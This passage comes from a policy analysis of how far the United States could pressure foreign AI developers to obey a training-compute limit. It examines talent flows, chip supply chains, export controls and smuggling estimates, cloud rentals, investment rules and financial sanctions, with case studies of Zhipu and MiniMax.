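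The estimate in Extinction Bounties is much too low for a law against "advancing AI". Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States alone, and many of them work on subjects such as medical software or image processing. India has another 50,460 and Germany 48,520. A law that exposed all of them to informers would affect at least 50 times as many people as the paper suggests.

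The number of researchers is also a poor guide to how strongly foreign governments would react. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew in June. A government that wanted such a model for its economy or armed forces would care about losing it, even if only a few people had trained it.

### What weakens the hold on talent

American policy is also reducing the number of people whom the United States could later threaten with the loss of a visa or a job. From 2018 the government restricted or threatened to restrict visas for Chinese students. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, for workers outside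 the country. A large AI company can afford that for a star researcher, but a university or start-up often can't.

Other countries are recruiting. China introduced a visa for young science graduates in October 2025. In Stanford HAI's 2025 data, which omit China, the United States had the largest net gain, followed by the United Kingdom with about five people a month and Saudi Arabia with three. These flows are small compared with the number of researchers already in America, so its hold on them should weaken slowly.

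The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. If they comply, American police cannot arrest them on arrival, and they have fewer chances to speak safely to American investigators.

Automation may matter more than any of these policies. AI systems already write much of the leading developers' code and are doing more of the work of running experiments. A company that needs fewer researchers is hurt less when some leave, and it has fewer people who could inform on it. If each insider has a 3% chance of informing, the earlier formula implies that cutting their number from 100 to ten lowers the chance of exposure from about 95% to 26%. As machines do more of the research, a country's leverage will depend less on its hold on people and more on its hold on chips.

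### Would personal fines drive researchers abroad?

A fine of $1 million for each day of work would give a researcher an obvious reason to leave. The 87 who stayed suggest that top researchers do not move easily, even under considerable pressure. But the United States was the best place to do frontier work during those years. A ban on frontier training would remove that attraction, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that researchers can now do frontier work in China without moving across the world or working in a second language.

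Research on taxes offers a rough guide to who would move. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), studied how top tax rates affected where the most successful inventors lived. When these inventors could keep 1% more of their income after tax, the number of foreign ones in a country rose by about 1%, while the number of domestic ones rose by about 0.03%. Foreigners were therefore far more mobile, which matters here because roughly seven in ten of the 2019 NeurIPS authors at American institutions had earned their first degree abroad. The same study found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes when their employer did more of its research there, which would help keep researchers at the big American laboratories.

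Unlike a tax, a fine is something researchers can avoid without moving. If the law forbade only the largest training runs, they could work instead on medical models, safety research or products built on existing systems. Most of the 40 professors in the Carnegie sample probably would not have to change anything. The people most likely to leave are those who care about building the most capable models and have another country to return to. There may not be many of them, but Yang's career suggests they could still matter a great deal.

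Leaving the United States would protect foreigners better than Americans. Congress could apply the law to American citizens anywhere in the world, and many would still have homes, pensions or relatives in the United States. A Chinese or French researcher who sold their American assets, moved abroad and only then joined a forbidden project would leave little for an American court to seize.

Researchers who emigrated would also need computing power to train their models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China. A researcher can move to Beijing or Paris in a week but can't bring along a data centre with tens of thousands of advanced chips.

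## How far do foreign developers depend on American chips and cloud services?

A researcher who leaves the United States to train a large model will probably still train it on American-designed chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. But none of the three manufactures its own chips, so the United States needs other countries' help to keep a foreign developer from getting them.

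### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, based in California, designs the circuits for its chips. TSMC prints them on silicon wafers in Taiwan, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of these machines. The manufacturer cuts each wafer into pieces called dies and packages them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough for the dies to keep computing. Server makers build the packages into racks, and cloud companies or developers install them in data centres.

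| Stage | Leading suppliers | Whose help the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon (United States) | Nobody's |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States) | The Netherlands and Japan |
| Manufacture and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | South Korea |
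| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (United States) | Countries that host American companies' sites abroad |

Taiwan matters most because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they end up (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

The foreign direct product rule covers chips that TSMC makes on American equipment, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from San Diego. But the rule doesn't give American officials access to Dutch factories or the identity of the real buyer behind a TSMC order. American controls on chipmaking machines would probably be much weaker if the Netherlands and Japan hadn't added their own export controls in 2023.

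Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where companies have their headquarters from where they produce. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves work in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while production for four takes place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor production is enough to give a government control. The United States is strongest in headquarters, and several of the factories it relies on are subject first to other governments.

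American chipmakers also depend partly on China. They buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. A complete break would therefore hurt China more, but it would hurt American companies too.

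### Who has the computing power

The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power, counting chips acquired since 2022, and its share is still growing. It reportedly took 78% of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Everybody else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, has roughly 18% of the computing power.

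Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their data centres are abroad and must follow local law, but the companies are still bound by American law. Developers outside the United States and China usually either rent computing power from an American company or buy chips from one.

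### What China can make for itself

China is the only country with a serious alternative to American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Epoch estimates that their total rated performance will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

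Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Half of the chips Huawei makes this year will use a slower kind of memory, and about a third will use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or that smugglers brought in. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will be enough for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely on that alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

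The circuits themselves are a longer-lasting problem because Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch does not expect China to produce its own until after 2030. SMIC's circuits are about half as dense as TSMC's. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together, 384 in one system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But its data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

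*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reaches a similar result even though it deliberately assumes very high Chinese production. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, yet Huawei's output still falls from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. IFP, another think tank, attributes China's shortage to American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. If that is right, the United States cannot enforce its most effective restriction alone.

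Huawei is nevertheless growing quickly. It expected $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). It has also overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia lost the lead after its official exports to China paused.

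### What the controls stopped and what got through

Export controls are the best test so far of American power over foreign AI developers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed weaker versions that complied, and the department tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the department required a licence for it in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

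Huawei had been under tighter restrictions since 2019 but still obtained more than 2.9 million AI dies from TSMC through front companies. IAPS calculates that these were enough to make over a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, far more than Chinese factories could have supplied at the time. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, so one undetected breach could have supplied the dies for more than a year of production at that rate.

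Smugglers brought finished chips into China as well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents and adjusts for false accusations and undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each typically sold, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power at the time and 3% of the world's.

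Much of this trade went through intermediaries. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on towards China. Other chips allegedly went missing through Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

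Epoch's central guess is that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of smuggled computing power, though the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. A 25% chance of being caught would not deter the developer in the earlier example that had moved its assets abroad, which obeyed only if the chance was above 40%. Paid informers might raise the rate, and a training run is harder to hide than a crate of servers. But IAPS describes BIS as largely unaware of when and where chips leak, even after several years of trying to stop them.

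No public figure appears to exist for the share of Chinese training that runs on American-designed chips, but Epoch's numbers allow a rough estimate of their share of Chinese hardware. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, the total was about two million. Smuggled chips and legally imported H20s together came to 880,000, or 44% of that. Adding the other chips China bought legally, including those from before the controls, would probably raise the American-designed share to around half at the end of 2025.

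The share for training could be higher. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a weaker version designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei's growth in 2026 would tend to lower the share.

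The Chinese government also restricts imports of American chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the government had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. A government willing to go without that many chips may not give in when the United States threatens to withhold more.

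### How far behind are Chinese models?

On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about as well as a closed American model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and Kimi's score was unchanged. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

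Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Two estimates in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against using one set of tests to track the gap over several years, because every test reflects the period when it was designed.

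One reading is that the controls failed. Four years after they began, anyone can download a Chinese model that is only a few months behind the best American ones. At release, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The gap has not obviously widened, even though the American lead in computing power has grown.

The other reading is that Chinese developers would have caught up completely if they could have bought chips freely. They clearly wanted more chips, since dealers in China charged 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers. Buyers would probably not have paid that much if the controls had no effect or Huawei's chips were just as good.

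The effect of extra chips on a model is hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold lead in computing power puts a country's models one to two years ahead. The American lead is about sevenfold, which would suggest a longer gap between American and Chinese models than most measurements have found. Part of the reason, according to the same essay, is that methods discovered in one country soon spread to the other. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that each country divides its chips among many companies. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI has between 5% and 10%, so neither can use the whole American total for one model. DeepSeek has barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips in a single project, it could close much of the gap without importing more.

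Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI computing power, and no export control limits what it can buy. Yet its open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December 2026, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Something other than access to chips explains Amazon's gap, and may explain part of the Chinese gap too. Lower spending may also contribute to the Chinese gap. According to public reports cited by the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, though the controls caused some of that difference.

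There is strong evidence that export controls have reduced the number of chips China can get, and they probably have. It's much less clear that they have kept Chinese models further behind than they would otherwise be. We can't observe how China would have done without the controls, and its models trail American ones by only a few months, a gap small enough that talent, money or the timing of a release could explain it.

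### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip can often rent one abroad. It sends its data to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, trains the model there and downloads the result. According to Epoch AI, American export controls generally permit such rentals if the customer is not on a sanctions list and avoids certain forbidden uses. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include rented chips.

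The enforcing country has more control over chips its companies rent out than over chips they sell. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold about 60% of the world's cloud services in 2025, counting ordinary computing as well as AI. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer is using, of what type and for how long, which is enough to estimate the size of a training run. It can also distinguish a large training run from ordinary uses such as hosting a website, because the training run may keep thousands of chips exchanging data continuously for three months. If the government ordered it to, the company could disconnect the customer the same day.

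A cloud provider normally can't see what its customers are computing, because customers may encrypt their data and contracts usually prevent the provider from inspecting it. The provider would have to ask a customer whether it had trained one large model or several smaller ones, and a false answer could support a fraud charge.

Customers can also hide who they are. A developer could rent through a subsidiary, a reseller or a new company with a Singaporean address. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Banks have done similar checks for decades, but criminals still open accounts. But the checks would work better on frontier training than on money laundering, because so few customers need tens of thousands of chips that a provider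 could investigate each one.

A developer might try to split a training run among several providers so that none sees the whole. This is difficult because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, and connections between data centres are much slower than those inside one. As methods for training across distant sites improve, providers would need to compare records to detect split runs, and they currently have little reason to do so.

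Disconnecting a customer also has limits, because developers save copies of a model throughout training in case of a breakdown. If an American provider cut a customer off on day 60 of a 100-day training run, the customer could take its latest copy to another data centre and finish there. It would lose some time and money, but it would lose the model only if it had no other data centre to use.

Many of the alternatives are outside direct American control. A Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese developer needs an American licence for the purchase, and the United States can attach conditions to it. But the Malaysian company controls the developer's access to the chips. If it ignored an order to disconnect the developer, American officials could refuse to sell it more chips and ask Malaysia for help, but the developer's training run would continue in the meantime.

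### Europe's dependence

European developers can buy American chips freely, but they would have fewer alternatives than Chinese developers if they lost that access. No European company makes a leading AI chip, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, compared with 15% for China.

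European governments have tried to reduce this dependence mainly by building data centres. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Public projects have also trained models without an American cloud provider. According to Mozilla, a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

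The Swiss supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, and the gigafactories probably will too. Such projects free Europeans from American cloud companies, but they still rely on American hardware. The enforcing country still loses leverage, because it can disconnect a Microsoft customer but not chips already bought and installed in Germany. If its chips were as fast as H100s, one gigafactory could do three training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time.

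Europe also has a hold on the United States. Without ASML's machines, TSMC could not make Nvidia's next chips. If the Dutch government objected to American fines on European laboratories, it could threaten to stop cooperating on the export controls against China, which depend on its help. It would be reluctant to, because ASML needs American parts and customers. But the United States would have to consider the possibility before treating a French developer like a Chinese one.

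### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is close to making several of these restrictions law. The text of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, released on 8 December 2026, contains three measures on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved each one earlier in the year, according to vote counts published by American Compass, a conservative group that lobbied for them.

| Measure | Committee vote | What it would do |
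|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | 42 to 2 | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress a say over advanced chip exports |
| Chip Security Act | 42 to 0 | Require companies to track advanced AI chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | 36 to 8 | Press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The bill's licence requirement for remote access would also close much of the gap that lets Chinese developers legally rent what they cannot import.

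The bill had not become law by 9 December. That day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days, after Nvidia's chief executive faced hostile questions about smuggling. The president would then have to sign the bill. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure from the defence package.

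Lawmakers have weakened parts of the package. Senate negotiators cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months in the summer, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Lawmakers also softened the MATCH Act, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. The act would still ban exports to China of several advanced tools that current rules allow, if those tools use American technology. Allies could keep selling tools that use no American technology, but few advanced tools are made without it.

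The remote-access licences would be the most useful of these measures for a bounty regime. The Commerce Department could grant one on condition that the customer stays below a training limit, reports its largest runs and carries insurance against fines. A customer that wanted to keep its licence would have a reason to comply, and the cloud company could check part of what the customer reported.

Chip tracking would be of limited help in enforcing AI limits, because a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes location checks as a way for regulators to detect smuggling, which has continued despite stricter enforcement. A chip found in Shenzhen when its paperwork said Kuala Lumpur would be strong evidence for an informer or an investigator. But thirty thousand chips in a licensed French data centre could be used to break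 a training limit without being moved.

The MATCH Act would take a few years to have its effect. By restricting the tools that SMIC needs, it would make Huawei's chips scarcer and American chips harder to replace. It would also use up goodwill in the Netherlands and Japan, which would have to give up sales for a policy that Congress wrote.

### Slowing a developer and making it obey

The Blackwell ban could weaken American power to enforce a training limit. A threat to cut off supplies works only on a developer that will keep receiving them if it complies. Under the ban, a Chinese developer can't buy Blackwell chips even if it follows American rules, so the threat of losing them gives it no reason to comply.

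Before restructuring, the developer in the earlier example obeyed because its expected loss of $2.65 billion exceeded its $2 billion gain. If the United States had already cut off all of the developer's access for other reasons, the expected loss would be only $150 million. The developer would then go ahead, though it might have fewer chips and need longer to finish.

Export controls and a bounty regime therefore require different policies on chip sales. A government that wants to keep China behind should deny it as many chips as possible, but to make Chinese developers accept a limit, it would have to sell them chips, or promise to and keep the promise for those that complied. Most members of Congress want to keep China behind and would find it hard to vote for the sales. The 18-month limit leaves room to offer future access, though developers have seen the rules change too often to count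 on it.

Chips that have already arrived are a further problem, because they will run for years even if Nvidia refuses to repair them or update their software. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch believes smugglers delivered by the end of 2025 would be enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, if a developer could gather and connect them. Based on rated performance, Huawei's production in 2026 would allow about 30 more, though its chips perform worse in practice.

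Old chips lose value relative to new ones. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, Epoch AI reports, and the world's total has grown even faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year. If that growth continued and China received no more chips, China's share of the total would drop from 10% to about 3% in a year. A developer that couldn't buy new chips would fall behind competitors that could.

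A legal limit on training compute, however, stays the same as chips improve. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes the same number of H100s in 2028 as in 2026, no matter how many faster chips American companies have. A developer that loses its supplier may never lead the field again but still be able to break the law several times a year. Denying it new chips would help most if the limit were far above what its existing hardware could reach, but a limit that high would leave a great deal of powerful AI legal.

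The United States could keep more control by selling chips that stop working unless the seller renews their license every few months. An owned chip would then be almost as easy to cut off as a rented one. But foreign buyers would know about this restriction, and Huawei could advertise chips without it.

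## How much do foreign AI developers need American customers and capital?

A foreign developer that already has enough chips may still want American customers and investors, and the enforcing country could threaten to deny it both. The strength of that threat depends on how much revenue and investment the developer would lose, which differs widely from one developer to the next.

### Who earns and raises money in America

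Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Alibaba also publishes its results, but AI is a small part of its shopping and cloud business. ByteDance's figures come from press reports. No breakdown of revenue by region appears to be public for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Mistral.

| Developer | Revenue from abroad | Revenue from the United States | Main known investors |
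|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | About 12% of on-site installations, then its main business (first half of 2025) | Under 1% of installations | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, a Beijing state fund |
| MiniMax | 61% (first half of 2026) | 20% (January to September 2025) | Alibaba, Tencent, Hillhouse, miHoYo |
| Alibaba | About 13% from its international shopping arm (year to March 2025) | No figure | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong |
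| ByteDance | About 25% (2024, reported) | No official figure | Founder, staff and global funds, including Susquehanna and General Atlantic |
| Moonshot | No figure | No figure | Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan |
| DeepSeek | No figure | No figure | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund |
| Mistral | No figure | No figure | ASML, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Nvidia |

Among the companies with published figures, MiniMax relies most on American customers. They supplied 20.4% of its revenue, or about $11 million, in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. MiniMax's total revenue has since grown quickly, to $117 million in the first half of 2026, according to 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (2026). Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) reports that annualised recurring revenue had reached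 $800 million by August.

If Americans still supplied a fifth of that, they would be paying MiniMax about $160 million a year. But in the first half of 2026, the company kept 17.9% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. At that margin, losing its American customers would reduce its gross profit by less than $30 million a year. By comparison, it spent $297 million on research and development in those six months.

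The loss might hurt more than this suggests, because MiniMax loses money and depends on investors who expect it to grow. Having American customers has also exposed it to American courts. MiniMax disclosed in a Hong Kong stock exchange listing document that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued it in a US federal court in September 2025.

Zhipu had much less American business to lose. In the first half of 2025 it earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. Only 860,000 yuan of that (about $120,000) came from a group of countries that included the United States. It has since switched to selling access online, so its American sales may have risen.

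Alibaba could give the United States an indirect hold on Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, since it has invested in all three and its shares trade in New York. But an investor under American pressure can't necessarily control the developer. In December 2025 Alibaba held 13.66% of MiniMax but only 3.64% of the votes, according to iTiger.

### What the Entity List did to Zhipu

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to listed organisations without a licence, TechCentral reported. Officials accused the company of working with China's military. Zhipu denied the accusation and said it already had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing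 would damage business confidence and foreign partnerships.

The next 20 months went well for Zhipu:

- Its revenue for 2025 rose 132% to 724 million yuan, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026).
- In January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong at HK$116.20 each. Small investors ordered 1,164 times as many as it had set aside for them, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026).
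- In the first half of 2026 it released GLM-5 and other models, and its revenue rose nearly fivefold to 954 million yuan ($142 million), as reported by Osawa, in *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*.
- In July it launched a sale of new shares to raise about $4 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).
- By August its annualised recurring revenue was $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026).

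Z.AI's shares traded at HK$1,230 on 1 September, more than ten times their January price, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

MiniMax is a rough comparison because it joined the Hong Kong exchange a day after Zhipu but, unlike Zhipu, was not on the Entity List. The two raised similar sums. Demand from small investors was higher for MiniMax, at 1,848 times the shares available to them, but its revenue then grew by 283%, compared with Zhipu's 400%. The companies differ in too many ways for this to measure the effect of being on the Entity List, but any harm to Zhipu was too small to be obvious from these figures.

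The listing did hurt Zhipu, which can't freely buy American chips or software. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) describes its growing use of Chinese chips to serve customers. Nobody outside the company can count the foreign partners that stayed away, though eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports offices in Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and the Middle East. Zhipu's workforce also shrank from about 1,000 to 800 by mid-2025, but Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) attributes the company's difficulties that year to competition from DeepSeek.

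Zhipu could also rent much of the computing power it could not buy. In the first half of 2025, it spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, including 1.15 billion on computing services.

Zhipu's case is a better test of blocking supplies than of closing a market, because the Entity List stops Americans from selling to Zhipu but not from buying its services. The listing also did not offer to restore Zhipu's access to American supplies in return for obeying a limit on training, as a bounty regime could. The case does show that a developer with customers and investors at home can grow very quickly while on an American blacklist.

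### Investment limits and stock listings

The United States already restricts investment in foreign developers according to how much compute they use. *Reverse CFIUS 制度对套壳 AI 产品的适用性分析* (解 and 任, 2025) describes a Treasury rule, in force since 2 January 2025, that limits American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model using more than 10^25 operations, and must report investments in companies that exceed 10^23. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to issue new regulations.

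The penalties fall on the American investor, not the developer. A bounty would work well against Americans who fund a forbidden training run, because they have assets in the United States and their own accountants could report them. But a developer with other sources of money could continue the run.

The rule mainly affects private companies, such as Moonshot or a new start-up looking for its first large investment. It generally exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans can buy Zhipu and MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX). Zhipu nevertheless excluded American investors from its original share sale. MiniMax's draft terms on HKEX appear to have allowed some sales in the United States.

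Neither company had trouble finding money elsewhere. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* reports that investors, including South Korea's Mirae Asset and China's E Fund, promised MiniMax about $349 million before its shares went on general sale. Zhipu's July share sale raised enough to pay for about six years of research and development at its spending rate in the first half of 2026. A month earlier, it had announced plans to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* (2026).

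In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, days before its Hong Kong share sale. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and found others to replace them. It listed before the end of the month and raised about $740 million, close to its original target.

Alibaba has more to lose, because many of its shareholders trade in New York. The United States could force it off the exchange, and its share price would probably fall. But investors can convert their New York shares into Hong Kong ones, and Alibaba made Hong Kong a second primary listing in 2024. Delisting would not affect a Chinese developer that has never listed in America.

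The Chinese government is also encouraging companies to raise money at home. Lockett argues in *China's Star IPOs are carrot to Beijing's stick* that China's stock market cannot compete with Wall Street, but that more domestic listings could help keep savings in the country. American capital markets are still the deepest in the world, and a developer wanting to build data centres on the scale of OpenAI's would be worse off without them. Zhipu's $4 billion is a lot for research but small compared with the budgets of the largest American laboratories.

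Mistral might suffer more than the Chinese companies if the Treasury extended its rule to France, because American venture funds have backed Mistral from the start. But the Dutch company ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025.

### Payments in dollars

The most severe financial penalty would be to cut a developer off from the dollar system. Banks usually settle international dollar payments through accounts in the United States, so the Treasury can order banks there to block the developer's money. American card networks and app stores would also have to stop serving it. Foreign banks often refuse sanctioned customers too, for fear of losing their own access to dollars.

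This would hurt MiniMax quickly, because most of its revenue comes from outside mainland China. It would also quickly hurt ByteDance, Alibaba's international shopping business and Mistral. DeepSeek could still sell to Chinese customers for yuan. A European developer could take payment in euros, but its bank might close its account rather than risk American penalties.

A frozen account still belongs to the developer until a court or a settlement transfers it, so freezing money does not by itself pay informers. Congress has let victims of terrorism collect some court awards from frozen assets, and it could write a similar rule for bounties. But as with fines, a developer could move its money before it is frozen.

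Freezing a large company's assets would also hurt its American suppliers, customers and investors. The United States did not put even Huawei on the Treasury's main list of companies whose assets banks must freeze. A developer as large as Alibaba might reasonably doubt that the United States would treat it more harshly.

### Models that earn nothing in America

A developer can gain American users without selling anything in the United States by publishing a model's weights for American companies to run on their own servers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Microsoft was offering it to cloud customers within ten days. Microsoft charged for the service, and DeepSeek didn't need an American office or bank account.

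Developers publish weights partly to attract users they could not easily reach otherwise. DIGITIMES connects Zhipu's turn to open models in 2025 with growing competition from DeepSeek. Free users build software around the model, report faults and make its developer better known, and some later pay for the developer's own service. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, found that Chinese models received about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones.

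Open weights reduce *V*, the value of access, because a developer that sells little in America would lose little from a ban on sales. Americans who had built products on the model would bear most of the losses.

But much of this distribution runs through American platforms. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, belongs to Microsoft. The American government could order both to remove a developer's work. GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 to comply with American sanctions, though it later obtained a licence to restore full service in Iran.

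Losing these sites would make a new model harder to find and probably slow its spread, but it would not keep determined users away for long. Alibaba runs a rival site, ModelScope, and users can copy files from one another. Mistral released its first model in 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network.

Congress's 2024 law against TikTok suggests a stronger method. It exposed app stores and hosting companies to fines of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed the app through them while ByteDance controlled it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google briefly removed the app.

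A similar law could fine American companies that hosted a model trained in breach of the limit. If a cloud company served the model to 100,000 Americans, a fine of $5,000 per user would total $500 million. The government could collect the money, and an informer would only need to find the model on a public website and link it to a training run that officials had already judged illegal. But most hosts would remove the model as soon as they received a warning, so there would be no fine to share with the informer. The ban would also again raise the unsettled question of whether publishing weights is protected speech, here for American publishers.

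### Europe's market without chips

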